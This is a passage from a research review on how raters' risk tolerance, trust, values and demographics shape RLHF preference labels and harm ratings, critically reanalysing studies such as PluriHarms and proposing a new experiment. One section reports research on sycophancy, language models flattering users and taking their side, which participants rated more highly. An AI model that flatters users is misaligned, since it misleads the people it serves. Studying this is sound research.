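Most people preferred the cautious model, and the average preference score was −0.45. Each extra point on the seven-point risk-tolerance survey was associated with a preference score 0.17 higher (95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.33). One standard deviation of risk tolerance corresponded to a difference of about 0.12 points, and risk tolerance explained 1.7% of the variance in preference scores (a correlation of about 0.13). The fitted line predicts a very slight preference for the cautious model even at 5.4, the highest survey score in the sample.

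This effect is very small for an individual rater, but it might not be for a whole pool. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that every score above zero counts as a label for the bolder answer. The bolder answer then gets about 32% of the labels from this pool, and 37% from a pool whose average risk tolerance is one standard deviation higher. The gap between the two answers' fitted scores would move by about 0.2 points. With the penalty of 0.1 used in the earlier calculations, this would multiply the odds of the bolder answer by about eight. A developer would have to recruit very selectively to get such a pool, though. Regional averages for risk taking differ by less than half a standard deviation in the 76-country survey by Falk and colleagues.

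The lotteries did not predict people's choices. People who took one standard deviation more risk in the lotteries scored 0.03 points lower on average (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.08). This is weak evidence against an effect, because lottery tasks are unreliable. If the lotteries and the survey measured the same trait, with the typical reliabilities that Bagaïni and colleagues found, the expected effect would be about 0.08 points, which is at the upper edge of the interval. Willingness to gamble for $10 may also have little to do with willingness to change careers.

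Participants judged Grok's answer to be the riskier one about four times as often as GPT's, so people who preferred Grok's answer were usually choosing the riskier one. But the two models probably differ in more than boldness, and some people may have preferred Grok for its style. Fish and colleagues tested this by having five models rewrite the answers in their own voices. The rewriting made little difference, but only language models rated the rewritten answers.

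A bigger problem with applying this result to paid raters is that the participants judged advice about their own lives, while the rater in the painkiller example decides what is safe for a stranger. In a second experiment, Fish and colleagues gave the same two tests to another 293 people, who also wrote advice on the first group's dilemmas. Their risk tolerance had no detectable relationship with how risky their advice was. The comparison is imperfect because writing advice is a different task from choosing between two answers, but it suggests that 0.12 points may overestimate the effect for raters who judge answers to other people's questions.

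### Risk attitudes and reliance on a machine's suggestions

Risk attitudes could also change how raters work. In *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Schmidt and Biessmann measured the risk attitudes of 248 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then had them label film reviews with help from a model.

The workers first chose repeatedly between a sure $0.25 and a lottery that paid between $0.25 and $6.25. In half of the lotteries they saw the exact chance of winning, and in the other half part of the odds was hidden. Schmidt and Biessmann assumed that a person values an option at

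$$SV = \left(p - \beta\,\frac{A}{2}\right) v^{\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the chance of winning, $v$ the prize and $A$ the share of the odds that is hidden. The two other numbers describe the person. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the person is risk averse. For example, a 25% chance of $1.00 has the same expected value as a sure $0.25. Someone with $\alpha = 0.5$ values the lottery at 0.25 and the sure payment at 0.5, and so declines the lottery. Someone with $\alpha = 1.5$ values the sure payment at only 0.125 and takes the lottery. A positive $\beta$ means that the person dislikes hidden odds. With $\beta = 0.4$ and half of the odds hidden, they treat a 50% chance as if it were 40%.

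The probability of choosing the lottery was a logistic function of the difference between the two values, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Schmidt and Biessmann fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to each worker's choices, and the fitted formula correctly predicted 83.5% of all choices. They classed 148 workers as risk averse and 100 as risk tolerant.

Next, every worker labelled the same 50 reviews as positive or negative. On average, a third of the workers saw only the review, a third also saw a simple model's prediction and the three words that had contributed most to it, and a third saw all of this plus the model's confidence. The model classified 80% of these reviews correctly, which is roughly as accurate as people are without help. Nobody learned the correct answers during the task.

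Showing workers the model's prediction made them agree with it significantly more often, but didn't make them more accurate. The effect came mainly from reviews the model got wrong, where seeing the prediction made workers more likely to repeat the mistake. The prediction was useful when the model was confident and harmful when it was uncertain.

Seeing the model's prediction made risk-averse workers agree with it more and lowered their accuracy. Risk-tolerant workers changed less. Among risk-averse workers, agreement rose most when the prediction appeared without the confidence figure, which suggests that seeing the model's uncertainty made them somewhat less willing to copy it. Workers' attitude to hidden odds made no significant difference, but only 21 workers were both risk tolerant and averse to hidden odds, or about seven for each version of the task.

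The evidence that risk-averse and risk-tolerant workers differ is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The reported significance levels (below 0.001 for risk-averse workers and 0.003 for risk-tolerant ones) seem to come from separate tests of each group. The risk-averse group was also 50% larger, so it would have produced a smaller p-value even if the effect had been the same in both groups. Schmidt and Biessmann don't report a direct test of whether the two effects differ. Sorting workers into two groups by a noisy lottery measure also misclassifies some of them, which would tend to hide a real difference.

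The result is surprising if we expect risk-averse people to be wary of machines. Perhaps workers who worried that a requester might reject their work felt safer agreeing with the model. The experiment measured only how often workers agreed with the model, not their motives or their trust in it.

The sentiment-labelling experiment suggests that a trait may determine whose mistakes a rater repeats. If risk-averse raters copy a model's errors, the errors all go in the same direction, and adding more such raters won't average them out. This would matter most for preference data if the labelling interface shows raters a model's score or critique of the answers they compare. The experiment can't show whether cautious raters favour cautious answers, because each review has a correct label and neither choice is more cautious than the other.

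### Personality and the rating of answers

*Personality Matters*, a personality study by Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025), found much larger effects. They recruited 32 university students, eight from each of the four types in the Keirsey Temperament Sorter, a self-assessment questionnaire that condenses the Myers–Briggs types. Half of each group worked with GPT-4 and half with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. Each student completed four tasks, such as analysing a table of student loans and writing a poem, and rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5 after each one.

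Rationals, the analytical type, gave GPT-4 an average of 4.3 and Claude 3.7. Idealists, the imaginative type, gave GPT-4 3.6 and Claude 4.4. These gaps are 1.31 and 1.44 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of psychology. The overall averages were almost the same, at 3.87 for GPT-4 and 3.85 for Claude, so Yunusov and colleagues conclude that averages hide real differences between users.

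The samples are too small to support this, because each gap compares four people with four others. If each person's average rating counts as one observation, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.2 to 2.8 for Rationals and from about −0.1 to 3.0 for Idealists, so neither gap is clearly different from zero. Comparing four types also gives four chances to find a large gap. If personality had no effect, about 38% of such studies would still find a gap of 1.31 or more in at least one type, and about 7% would find it in at least two. The pattern may be worth a larger study, but it could easily be chance. The nearly equal overall averages don't settle the question, because we would also expect them if the models were equally helpful to everyone.

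Another problem is that each student used only one model, so nobody chose between the two. If the four Rationals who worked with Claude happened to be harsh raters, their harshness would look like a preference for GPT-4. Harshness or leniency cancels out in a preference label, because the same person judges both responses. The questionnaire is also weak. It measures neither risk tolerance nor trust, and Yunusov and colleagues acknowledge that it may be less precise than the Big Five, the standard set of five continuous personality traits. They chose it because types are easier to balance in a small sample.

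*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), offers a better test with 50 times as many people. It studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and tell them they are right. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being someone whom most readers had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read an answer that either took their side or didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model instructed either to justify their behaviour or to criticise it. All of them completed a ten-question Big Five survey and a scale of attitudes towards AI.

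In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9% higher than that of the critical ones. Some characteristics, including agreeableness and AI use, were related to how participants rated the model in general, but that effect would cancel out when two answers are compared. None significantly changed the gap between sycophantic and critical answers, which is what would affect preference labels.

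Cheng and colleagues could have missed a small difference between people. Their ten questions included only two for each of the five traits, and showing that a preference varies between people takes a much larger sample than showing that it exists on average. Psychologists usually count trust in other people as one part of agreeableness, so the result is also the closest thing to evidence about interpersonal trust. But two questions about agreeableness are a poor substitute for a trust scale, and the AI answers differed in flattery, not in how much they relied on the user's honesty.

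### Beliefs about what the agent will do next

Trust in AI may affect a label even when the rater can see exactly what the AI did. A rater might compare two clips of a self-driving car, one where it takes a short road along the edge of a cliff and one where it takes a longer road inland. Both drives end safely. A rater who thinks the car is an excellent driver will prefer the short road, while one who expects it to make a mistake next time will prefer the long one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) builds this effect into a model of how people choose.

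The simplest models of RLHF assume that raters add up the rewards they see in each clip. Another kind assumes that raters judge each action by how good it would be if the agent then behaved perfectly. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect behaviour with the behaviour that the rater expects:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\Big[\sum_{\text{clip 1}} \gamma^t A_b(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\text{clip 2}} \gamma^t A_b(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)$$

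This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a different score. The advantage $A_b(s_t,a_t)$ is how much better action $a_t$ is in situation $s_t$ than what the agent would usually do there, if the agent later behaves as the rater believes it will. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps. Here $\alpha$ measures how consistent the rater is.

One of the paper's examples shows how two raters with the same risk tolerance can give opposite labels to the same clip if they disagree about how likely the agent is to win. The agent can take a safe step worth 0 or a risky step, after which it either wins or loses the same amount, say 1. A rater who expects it to win 80% of the time values the risky step at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and prefers it. A rater who expects it to win 30% of the time values the risky step at 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and prefers the safe one.

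Which belief should a rater have? According to Dandekar and colleagues, raters should assume the abilities that the agent can realistically reach through training, which may fall well short of perfection. They prove that if a rater misjudges the value of a single action by $\delta$, the trained agent's expected return $J$ satisfies

$$J \;\ge\; J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J^*$ is the return under the ideal belief. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most ten times the rater's error. The reason is that a wrong label can make the agent choose the wrong action every time it returns to the same situation. The proof assumes that raters are perfectly consistent, that each comparison shows a single step and that the agent stores a separate decision for every situation. A language model does not meet the last condition, since training on one question changes its answers to others.

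Dandekar and colleagues then simulated raters with wrong beliefs about how often an agent moved at random. The agent had to cross a grid of 49 squares to a goal without falling off a cliff, and some fraction of its moves were random. The raters assumed a fraction that could differ from the real one. The average returns after training were as follows.

| Error rate raters assumed | Real rate 0% | Real rate 10% | Real rate 30% | Real rate 50% |
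|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Raters with an accurate belief produced the best agent in three of the four columns, but the agent with a 10% error rate did better when raters assumed it was flawless. Distrusting a capable agent was especially harmful. Raters who assumed a 10% error rate cut the return of an agent that never moved randomly by more than half, while raters who assumed the agent was flawless lowered its return by only about one point when half of its moves were random. These results come from a single small grid, so they may not hold generally.

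The theory also depends on real raters' beliefs affecting their labels. To test this, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of new clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car was faster and the other left more room for error. After filtering, each group had 46 people. Those who saw the crash chose the safer clips more often than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). If we draw one person at random from each of these two groups and ignore ties, the one who saw the crash is the more cautious rater about 65% of the time. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either.

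This result is less certain because only 146 of the 259 participants passed the checks, and because Dandekar and colleagues used only the answers that people said they were extremely confident in. If the video changed how confident people felt, this filter might have created some of the difference. The crash might also have made people think about road accidents in general, not only this car's abilities. But participants who saw the crash wrote more critical comments about the car's skills, which suggests that their opinion of the car did change.

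The videos changed raters' trust in AI, specifically their belief in an AI's competence, and the change may have lasted only a few minutes. The experiment didn't measure whether people who are generally inclined to trust machines label differently. But it shows that low trust in AI and low risk tolerance can look the same in the data, because both make raters choose the safer option.

The idea probably also applies to chatbots, although the experiment did not test one. A rater who expects the model to handle follow-up questions well might accept the plain yes in the painkiller example, since the model could still correct itself if the user mentioned kidney disease. A rater who expects it to miss such a detail has more reason to want the warning in the first answer. The effect should be stronger for AI agents that act over many steps, because most of the consequences come after the part the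 rater sees.

### Source labels and trust in AI text

Another way to study trust is to show people the same text but change who they think wrote it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) did this with answers from Google's AI Overviews. They told some of their 4,927 US adult participants that AI had produced the answers, and presented identical text to others as ordinary search results. On average, participants trusted the answers less and were less willing to share them when they believed AI had written them. The drop in trust is less certain because its significance level changed when Li and Aral checked it by repeatedly reassigning the labels at random, whereas the result for sharing held up.

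Participants trusted the AI answers more if they had a college degree, had worked in technology or used AI often, and Republicans trusted them more than Democrats did. These group averages don't measure a disposition to trust.

Fake or broken references increased trust in AI answers as much as valid ones did, and references had a larger effect on people with less education. This is more worrying for preference data than the general distrust of AI text. Raters in RLHF usually know that both answers come from AI, so general distrust affects both equally, but trust in references favors one answer when only that answer has them. If less educated raters are more easily swayed by references, the makeup of the rater pool could affect how much a model learns to add them, real or fake.

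Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found in *Label Over Logic?* that source labels affected how logical people rated a comment only when it contained a fallacy. Their 505 participants rated 32 comments on news stories, and half of the comments were fallacious. All groups saw the same comments, but some were told that a human had written them, some that AI had, some that one had helped the other, and some nothing about the author. Fallacious comments scored 3.35 out of 5 with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label, while sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label. Participants who believed that a human had done most of the writing also spent about three minutes less on the task, so they may have read less critically.

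Sound comments scored about 0.5 points higher than fallacious ones under the human label and about 1.3 points higher under the AI label. If a rater's disposition to trust AI narrows this gap as the human label did, trusting raters would still tend to prefer the better of two AI answers, but less strongly, and would pick the flawed one more often. That is a guess, since Nahar and colleagues varied the label and not the reader's disposition.

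People's stated trust in AI can also conflict with their opinion of text it writes. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 142 people health information written by either professionals or a language model, and labelled some of each correctly and some incorrectly. Participants trusted a text more when the label named a professional, but they also trusted the language model's texts more than the professionals', regardless of the label. A rater who says on a questionnaire that they would never take medical advice from a machine may therefore still prefer its answer.

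Suspicion of AI may have little effect on ratings when text is unlabelled. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that readers found unlabelled posts equally trustworthy whether or not AI had altered them. Readers who said they judged posts by whether they "sounded like AI" gave the altered ones lower ratings, but this rarely affected the result because people could identify AI text only slightly better than chance. When comparing two AI answers for preference data, such readers might penalise the one that sounds more like a machine, which could teach a model to sound human without making it more accurate.

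### The missing data on interpersonal trust

All of these experiments concern trust in AI. Interpersonal trust, which should affect whether a rater believes the user, is a separate disposition. Montag and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between the two. No preference dataset appears to include a standard measure of interpersonal trust. The data from Fish and colleagues does cover risk tolerance, with two pairs of answers per rater.

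Some datasets come close to linking raters' traits with their preferences between answers. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) recorded how much each of 230 raters trusted language models. It found that 70% trusted them fully or somewhat and 15% distrusted them, but the raters labelled Reddit posts and did not choose between answers. *PACIFIC* (2026) combines preferences with scores for the Big Five traits, but both describe invented user statements, and nobody measured a real rater's personality. Other projects gave raters questionnaires about morality and values rather than caution or trust.

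An experiment to fill the gap wouldn't be very expensive. Raters would first answer a general question about risk taking, DOSPERT's health questions, a scale of trust in AI and a scale of interpersonal trust. For interpersonal trust, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reproduces three suitable questions from the European Social Survey, each answered from 0 to 10: whether most people can be trusted, whether most would take advantage of you or try to be fair, and whether people mostly try to be helpful or look out for themselves. Since the first question partly measures caution, an analysis should check whether the other two alone give the same result.

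The rating itself should happen several days later. If raters did everything in one sitting, a bad mood could make them both report less trust and choose safer answers, and a passing state would look like a stable trait. Every rater would compare the same pairs, each with one direct and one hedged answer to the same question. The pairs would differ in three ways:

- how much harm the direct answer could do, from a film recommendation to a drug dose;
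- whether that harm depends on the user's honesty, as when a user says that they need the dose for a patient;
- whether the direct answer, the hedged one or neither relies on an unsupported claim.

A mixed-effects model, which separates differences between raters from differences between pairs, could then estimate the effect of each trait:

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = a_j + u_i + b_1 R_i H_j + b_2 T_i D_j + b_3 M_i C_j$$

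Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that rater $i$ chooses the hedged answer in pair $j$, $a_j$ is that answer's general appeal, and $u_i$ is the rater's overall liking for hedged answers. $R_i$, $T_i$ and $M_i$ are the rater's risk tolerance, interpersonal trust and trust in AI. The full model would also include each of these three on its own. $H_j$ is the possible harm, and $D_j$ is 1 if the harm depends on the user's honesty and 0 if not. $C_j$ is 1 if the direct answer contains an unsupported claim, −1 if the hedged one does and 0 if neither does.

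If the hypotheses are right, all three $b$ coefficients will be negative. Risk-tolerant raters will choose fewer hedged answers as the stakes rise, trusting raters will choose fewer when the user's honesty matters, and raters who trust AI will favour the answer with the unsupported claim. If a trait has the same effect across questions, whether they are about films or drugs, it probably reflects a taste in style more than a judgement about danger or honesty.

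If the true correlation is 0.13, as Fish and colleagues found, a study with two pairs per rater would need about 460 raters for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of risk tolerance. Their study had only slightly more than a 50% chance. Thirty or forty pairs per rater would measure each person's preferences much more precisely, so fewer raters might be enough to detect the overall effect, although differences between kinds of pair are harder to detect. A study could also tell half of the raters at the start that nobody will check their labels against any guidelines. If cautious raters favour hedged answers only when they expect a check, they are probably protecting their jobs rather than the user.

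## Disagreement studies that recorded raters' values and moral outlook

Researchers who study disagreement between raters have mostly measured values, moral beliefs and attitudes, not risk tolerance or trust. Their most detailed dataset is PluriHarms, in which every rater judged every item and answered several standard psychological questionnaires.

### The PluriHarms ratings and questionnaires

For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) needed chatbot requests that people would disagree about. They took 5,692 requests from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful. In one series, the mildest version asks how to buy a gun legally in the United States, a middle one asks whether private sales are untraceable, and the last asks for a guide to smuggling guns. A search algorithm then picked 150 of the 62,612 versions,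 taking nearly two thirds from the middle of the scale.

In the main study, 108 people in the United States answered 60 questions about themselves, took a two-minute break, and then rated all 150 requests in random order. For each request, they imagined that a chatbot had given a helpful and accurate answer, and scored the potential harm from 0 to 100. Eight people failed attention checks, which left 100 raters and 15,000 ratings.

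The questionnaires covered life values (such as power, benevolence and stimulation), empathy, intellect and imagination, knowledge of AI, and moral foundations. Moral foundations are concerns that people weigh differently when they judge right and wrong: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Many of the 21 resulting scores were highly correlated, so Li and colleagues condensed them into three factors:

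- an authority factor, which sets power and authority against concern for everyone's welfare;
- a prosocial factor, which combines concern about harm and fairness with empathy, imagination and knowledge of AI;
- a tradition factor, which sets tradition, authority and purity against pleasure and stimulation.

### Traits that predicted the ratings

Raters who had experienced more toxicity online, or who used social media more often, gave higher harm ratings. Raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not predict ratings on their own. The result for online toxicity is hard to interpret, because people who readily see harm in a text will probably also remember encountering more toxicity.

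Together, the traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Adding interactions between traits raised this to 6.9%. For example, the prosocial factor mattered more among educated raters, and political differences were larger among people with more experience of toxicity. Features of the requests explained 27.3%. Raters scored requests that involved harm to children, self-harm or crime higher than requests where the danger was psychological or social.

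Li and colleagues also tested whether raters with different traits reacted to different kinds of request. They found 21 significant interactions.

| Raters who were more… | Gave more weight to | Gave less weight to |
|---|---|---|
| Authority-oriented | Sexual content | Harm to children, justice and fairness |
| Prosocial | | Community cohesion, harm to liberty |
| Traditional | | Economic harm |
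| Liberal | Harm to children, intellectual property | |
| Religious | Sexual content, social harm | |
| Likely to be white | Harm to children, crime, self-harm, security risks | Sexual content, health |
| Likely to be straight | Harm to children | Discrimination |
| Advanced in age | | Psychological harm |
| Wealthy | | Self-harm |
| Active on social media | | Harm to children |

These effects are tiny. The largest is 0.036 standard deviations, for authority-oriented raters and sexual content. Scores run from 0 to 100, so their standard deviation can't exceed 50, which makes this effect less than two points. The 13 traits and 62 request features allow about 800 interactions, so some of the weaker results are probably due to chance. But nine of the 21 had p-values below 0.001, and chance alone would produce about one.

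### How much 2.3% of the variance means

A small share of the total variance can hide a fairly large difference between raters. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a standard model that splits each rating into parts. For rater $j$ and request $i$, it is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is how harmful raters in general find the request, $v_j$ is how severe the rater is in general, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else, including the rater's particular opinion of that request. A rater's education is the same for all 150 requests, so on its own it can explain only $v_j$. The total variance also includes $u_i$, which has nothing to do with differences between raters. If all the requests had been equally harmful, the same raters would have produced a higher percentage.

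The effect looks bigger in points. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about 33 points, traits that explain 2.3% of the variance shift a rater's scores by $\sqrt{0.023} \times 33$, or about five points, for each standard deviation of the combined traits. Two raters one standard deviation above and below the average would then differ by about ten points on every request, enough to move many borderline requests across the middle of the scale.

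Li and colleagues defend the 2.3% by arguing that most of the variation comes from the requests, so traits could never have explained much. They also argue that adding traits clearly improved their model's fit.

The first argument is only partly right. Li and colleagues predicted ratings from a language model's internal representation of each request and explained 39.1% of the variance, which they call a practical upper bound for this kind of prediction. The requests therefore probably account for less than half of the variation. The share may be even smaller in other tasks. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI answers about mental health, and only about 27% of the variance reflected differences between the answers.

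Li and colleagues don't report what share of the variance lies between raters, which is the most that traits could have explained, but published figures allow a rough estimate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that raters who judged similar requests consistently gave scores 13 points higher on average than less consistent raters. Their test statistic implies that raters' average scores have a standard deviation of about 14 points. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 31 to 37 points, then 14% to 20% of the variance comes from how severe raters are in general. The traits explained roughly a seventh of that share.

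Even this seventh may be due to chance. With 100 raters, 13 traits unrelated to the scores would explain on average 13/99, or about 13%, of the variance in raters' average scores. That is 1.8% to 2.6% of the total variance, and Li and colleagues found 2.3%. The 6.9% is no more convincing, because their method chose 24 predictors from 91 candidates. Twenty-four unrelated predictors would explain about 24% of the variance between raters, and more if an algorithm had picked the best ones from a larger set.

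The argument about model fit has the same weakness. The trait model included a term for each request but none for each rater, so it treated 150 ratings from one person as 150 separate pieces of evidence about, say, the effect of education. By the estimate above, this makes the standard errors at least four times too small, and a trait with no effect would appear significant more than half the time. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) avoid this problem in *Activating the Annotator*, their study of hate speech, by basing their main tests on one average per rater.

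A sample of 100 raters is too small to detect an effect this small, so the traits may still have one. With 1,000 raters, 13 meaningless traits would explain only about 1.3% of the differences between raters by chance. Raters in PluriHarms did differ in ways that carried over from one request to another, though the questionnaires captured little of this. Language models given a rater's own earlier scores predicted that rater's other scores better than models given the group's averages.

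### From harm ratings to preference labels

PluriHarms measured neither risk tolerance nor interpersonal trust. Its closest measure to risk tolerance is how much people value stimulation, but the 47-country comparison by Falk and colleagues suggests that answers to such questions are only weakly related to risk taking. It has no close substitute for trust.

The raters in PluriHarms also scored requests and never compared two answers. A rater who scores everything ten points higher may just use the scale differently, which would cancel out in a preference label. But the rater may instead believe that helpful answers to these requests do more harm, and that belief would not cancel out when one answer helps and the other refuses, because the refusal gives the user nothing dangerous. The PluriHarms data can't distinguish these two explanations, but a follow-up study could do so by having the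 same raters choose between a helpful answer and a refusal for some of the requests.

### Moral foundations in 21 countries

A much larger study, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), had 4,309 raters in 21 countries, enough to detect small effects. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 social media comments on a five-point scale, then completed a questionnaire on six moral foundations. Care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination) mattered most to the ratings.

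Raters in the Arab countries and Latin America gave the highest average ratings, while those in East Asia and Oceania gave the lowest. These differences remained when Davani and colleagues gave raters a definition of offensive language. But country explained only 2.9% of the variance and region 0.7%, compared with 39.5% for differences between individuals.

People who scored one point higher on care than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points. A country's average care and purity scores had no significant effect. Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values matter far more than geography, but the 39.5% includes every consistent difference between raters, not only moral ones. Ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.35 points. Even if care scores varied by a full point, which is a lot on a scale from 1 to 5, care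 would explain only

$$\frac{0.14^2}{1.35^2} \approx 1\%$$

of the variance. As in PluriHarms, raters differ a great deal and the questionnaire predicts only a small part of it.

The study also found higher offensiveness ratings in countries that score high on uncertainty avoidance, a measure of how uncomfortable a society is with ambiguity. This is at most an indirect hint that cautious individuals find more comments offensive, because the 21 countries differ in many other ways, and within each country the cautious people could be the more lenient raters.

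### When the questionnaire resembles the task

Attitudes predict ratings much better when they concern the subject of the text. In an influential earlier study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and then answer questions about seven attitudes. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing.

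The more a rater agreed with statements that deny racial inequality or express resentment of minorities, the less racist they found the prejudiced posts. The correlation was −0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation in ratings between raters. Correlations with general dispositions were weaker, at 0.44 for altruism and 0.29 for empathy. One reason for this gap is that the questionnaire about racial attitudes overlaps with the task. Someone who thinks racism is no longer a serious problem will naturally see less of it in a post about "white history month". Risk tolerance has no such overlap with most texts, so its effect should be closer to that of empathy or smaller.

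The correlation is also high because Sap and colleagues averaged each rater's scores over five posts, which removes much of the noise. In a second study, 173 people rated a selection of 571 posts and answered one question per attitude. In a mixed-effects model of individual ratings, the coefficient for racist beliefs was only −0.19. The shorter questionnaire and wider range of posts probably contributed to the drop.

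Raters with racist beliefs found the prejudiced posts less racist but the posts in African American English slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09). Averaging over all 15 posts would have partly hidden these opposite effects, as in the earlier example of cautious raters scoring hedged and direct answers.

Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with those of Perspective API, a widely used program that rates the toxicity of text. Its scores for prejudiced posts correlated at 0.29 with the judgements of raters high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of other raters, a difference just short of statistical significance. Davani and colleagues found slightly higher agreement between the program and raters who scored high on care. Neither result shows the source of these differences, because neither team knew the attitudes of the people who labelled the program's training data.

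A rater's values may also affect what they notice in a text. For *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,079 Americans which of 19 values they saw in posts from X. For eight of the values, including personal security and stimulation, people who held the value were more likely to see it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. Raters often disagreed, even after training and a qualifying test. The average correlation between two people's ratings of a post was 0.20.

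In the painkiller example, a rater who cares a lot about safety might therefore see more concern for the user in answer B's advice to consult a pharmacist, while another sees evasion. The first rater would choose B partly because of that reading, even if both gave the same weight to possible harm. This goes beyond what Epstein and colleagues tested, since their raters judged posts by people and did not choose between AI answers.

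### Inferring a rater's rules from their labels

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) infers each rater's safety rules from their labels instead of asking raters about their values. A language model first marks which concepts appear in each conversation, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject". For each rater, a simple program then learns which combinations of concepts lead to the label "unsafe". It classifies a conversation as safe unless one of the learned rules applies.

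To test the method, Oesterling and colleagues instructed one language model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The rules they inferred from the labels correctly distinguished the two models. They also had a language model edit unsafe texts to remove the features the rules had identified. For most of the edited texts, the rules correctly predicted the new label. Both tests used language models as raters, so the rules for human raters are less certain.

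Oesterling and colleagues then studied 123 people who had each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations in the DICES dataset. Some had called a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the instructions covered only the chatbot's response. Others had objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions were unclear about these two kinds of response.

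These findings suggest another explanation for the link between education and harm ratings in PluriHarms. Its raters had to imagine a helpful, accurate answer and judge how harmful that answer could be. If less educated raters more often judged the user's intentions instead, they could have given higher scores without being more cautious or holding different values. Li and colleagues tested reading comprehension beforehand, but all 202 people passed, so the test was probably too easy to rule this out.

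The method reveals little about tolerant raters, because its rules can only mark a conversation as unsafe. Someone who labels few conversations unsafe because they value free access to information ends up with a short list of rules, and so does someone who barely reads the text. Oesterling and colleagues also found different rules for different demographic groups, but explicitly avoid causal claims about these differences. A follow-up study could measure the same raters' risk tolerance and check whether cautious people share particular rules, such as treating any drug dose as unsafe.

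### Confounds that remain

Correlations like these can be useful even if nobody knows what causes them. If older raters reliably give higher harm scores, a developer can expect higher scores from an older pool doing the same task. But to know whether caution causes the difference, or whether clearer instructions would remove it, the developer needs to rule out several other explanations.

The order of the questions may affect raters' scores. In the hate speech study by Munir and colleagues, some of the 104 raters first read about a public dispute and talked to a chatbot about their own experiences, which the chatbot turned into a short personal story. These raters gave an average harm score of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for those who started rating straight away, and they scored 25 of the 30 posts higher. They also agreed less with one another. Raters recruited for relevant life experience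 did not give significantly different harm scores from the other raters.

The 60 questions about morals, values and empathy in PluriHarms may have had a similar effect, since raters answered them just before they began rating. That could have raised all the scores, or strengthened the link between people's stated values and their ratings. Davani and colleagues and Sap and colleagues asked their questions after the rating. This avoids the problem, but someone who has just read 40 offensive comments may express more concern about harm than they would on another day. Randomly varying the order would show how much it matters.

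The instructions can also influence which values raters express. For *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to identify moral foundations in 5,372 comments that people wrote while rating AI-generated images. They found that the guidelines affected both which images people flagged and the moral reasons they gave, although people raised concerns about purity without being prompted. A third of the 637 raters wrote no comments. Comments are a poor substitute for a questionnaire because they depend on the task and on who likes to explain their ratings.

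Finally, traits are correlated with one another. Conservative raters in PluriHarms were more religious, and older raters had higher incomes. A regression can separate the effects of traits that researchers measured, though only roughly with 100 people, but not those of traits they left out. If cautious people use social media less, some of the apparent effect of social media could come from risk tolerance, which could also hide a larger effect in the opposite direction.

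## Demographic audits of feedback datasets

Developers who publish anything about their raters usually report demographics such as age, sex, nationality and education, not measures of caution or trust. If demographics predicted these traits well, a developer could still use them to tell whether a pool of raters was unusually cautious or distrustful.

### Who labelled the early datasets

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 of them answered, so the demographics of about half the group are unknown. About three quarters of respondents were under 35 and nine in ten had a degree. The nationality percentages work out to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries.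 Ten of the 19 gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, probably because the published list of options has no entry for South Asians.

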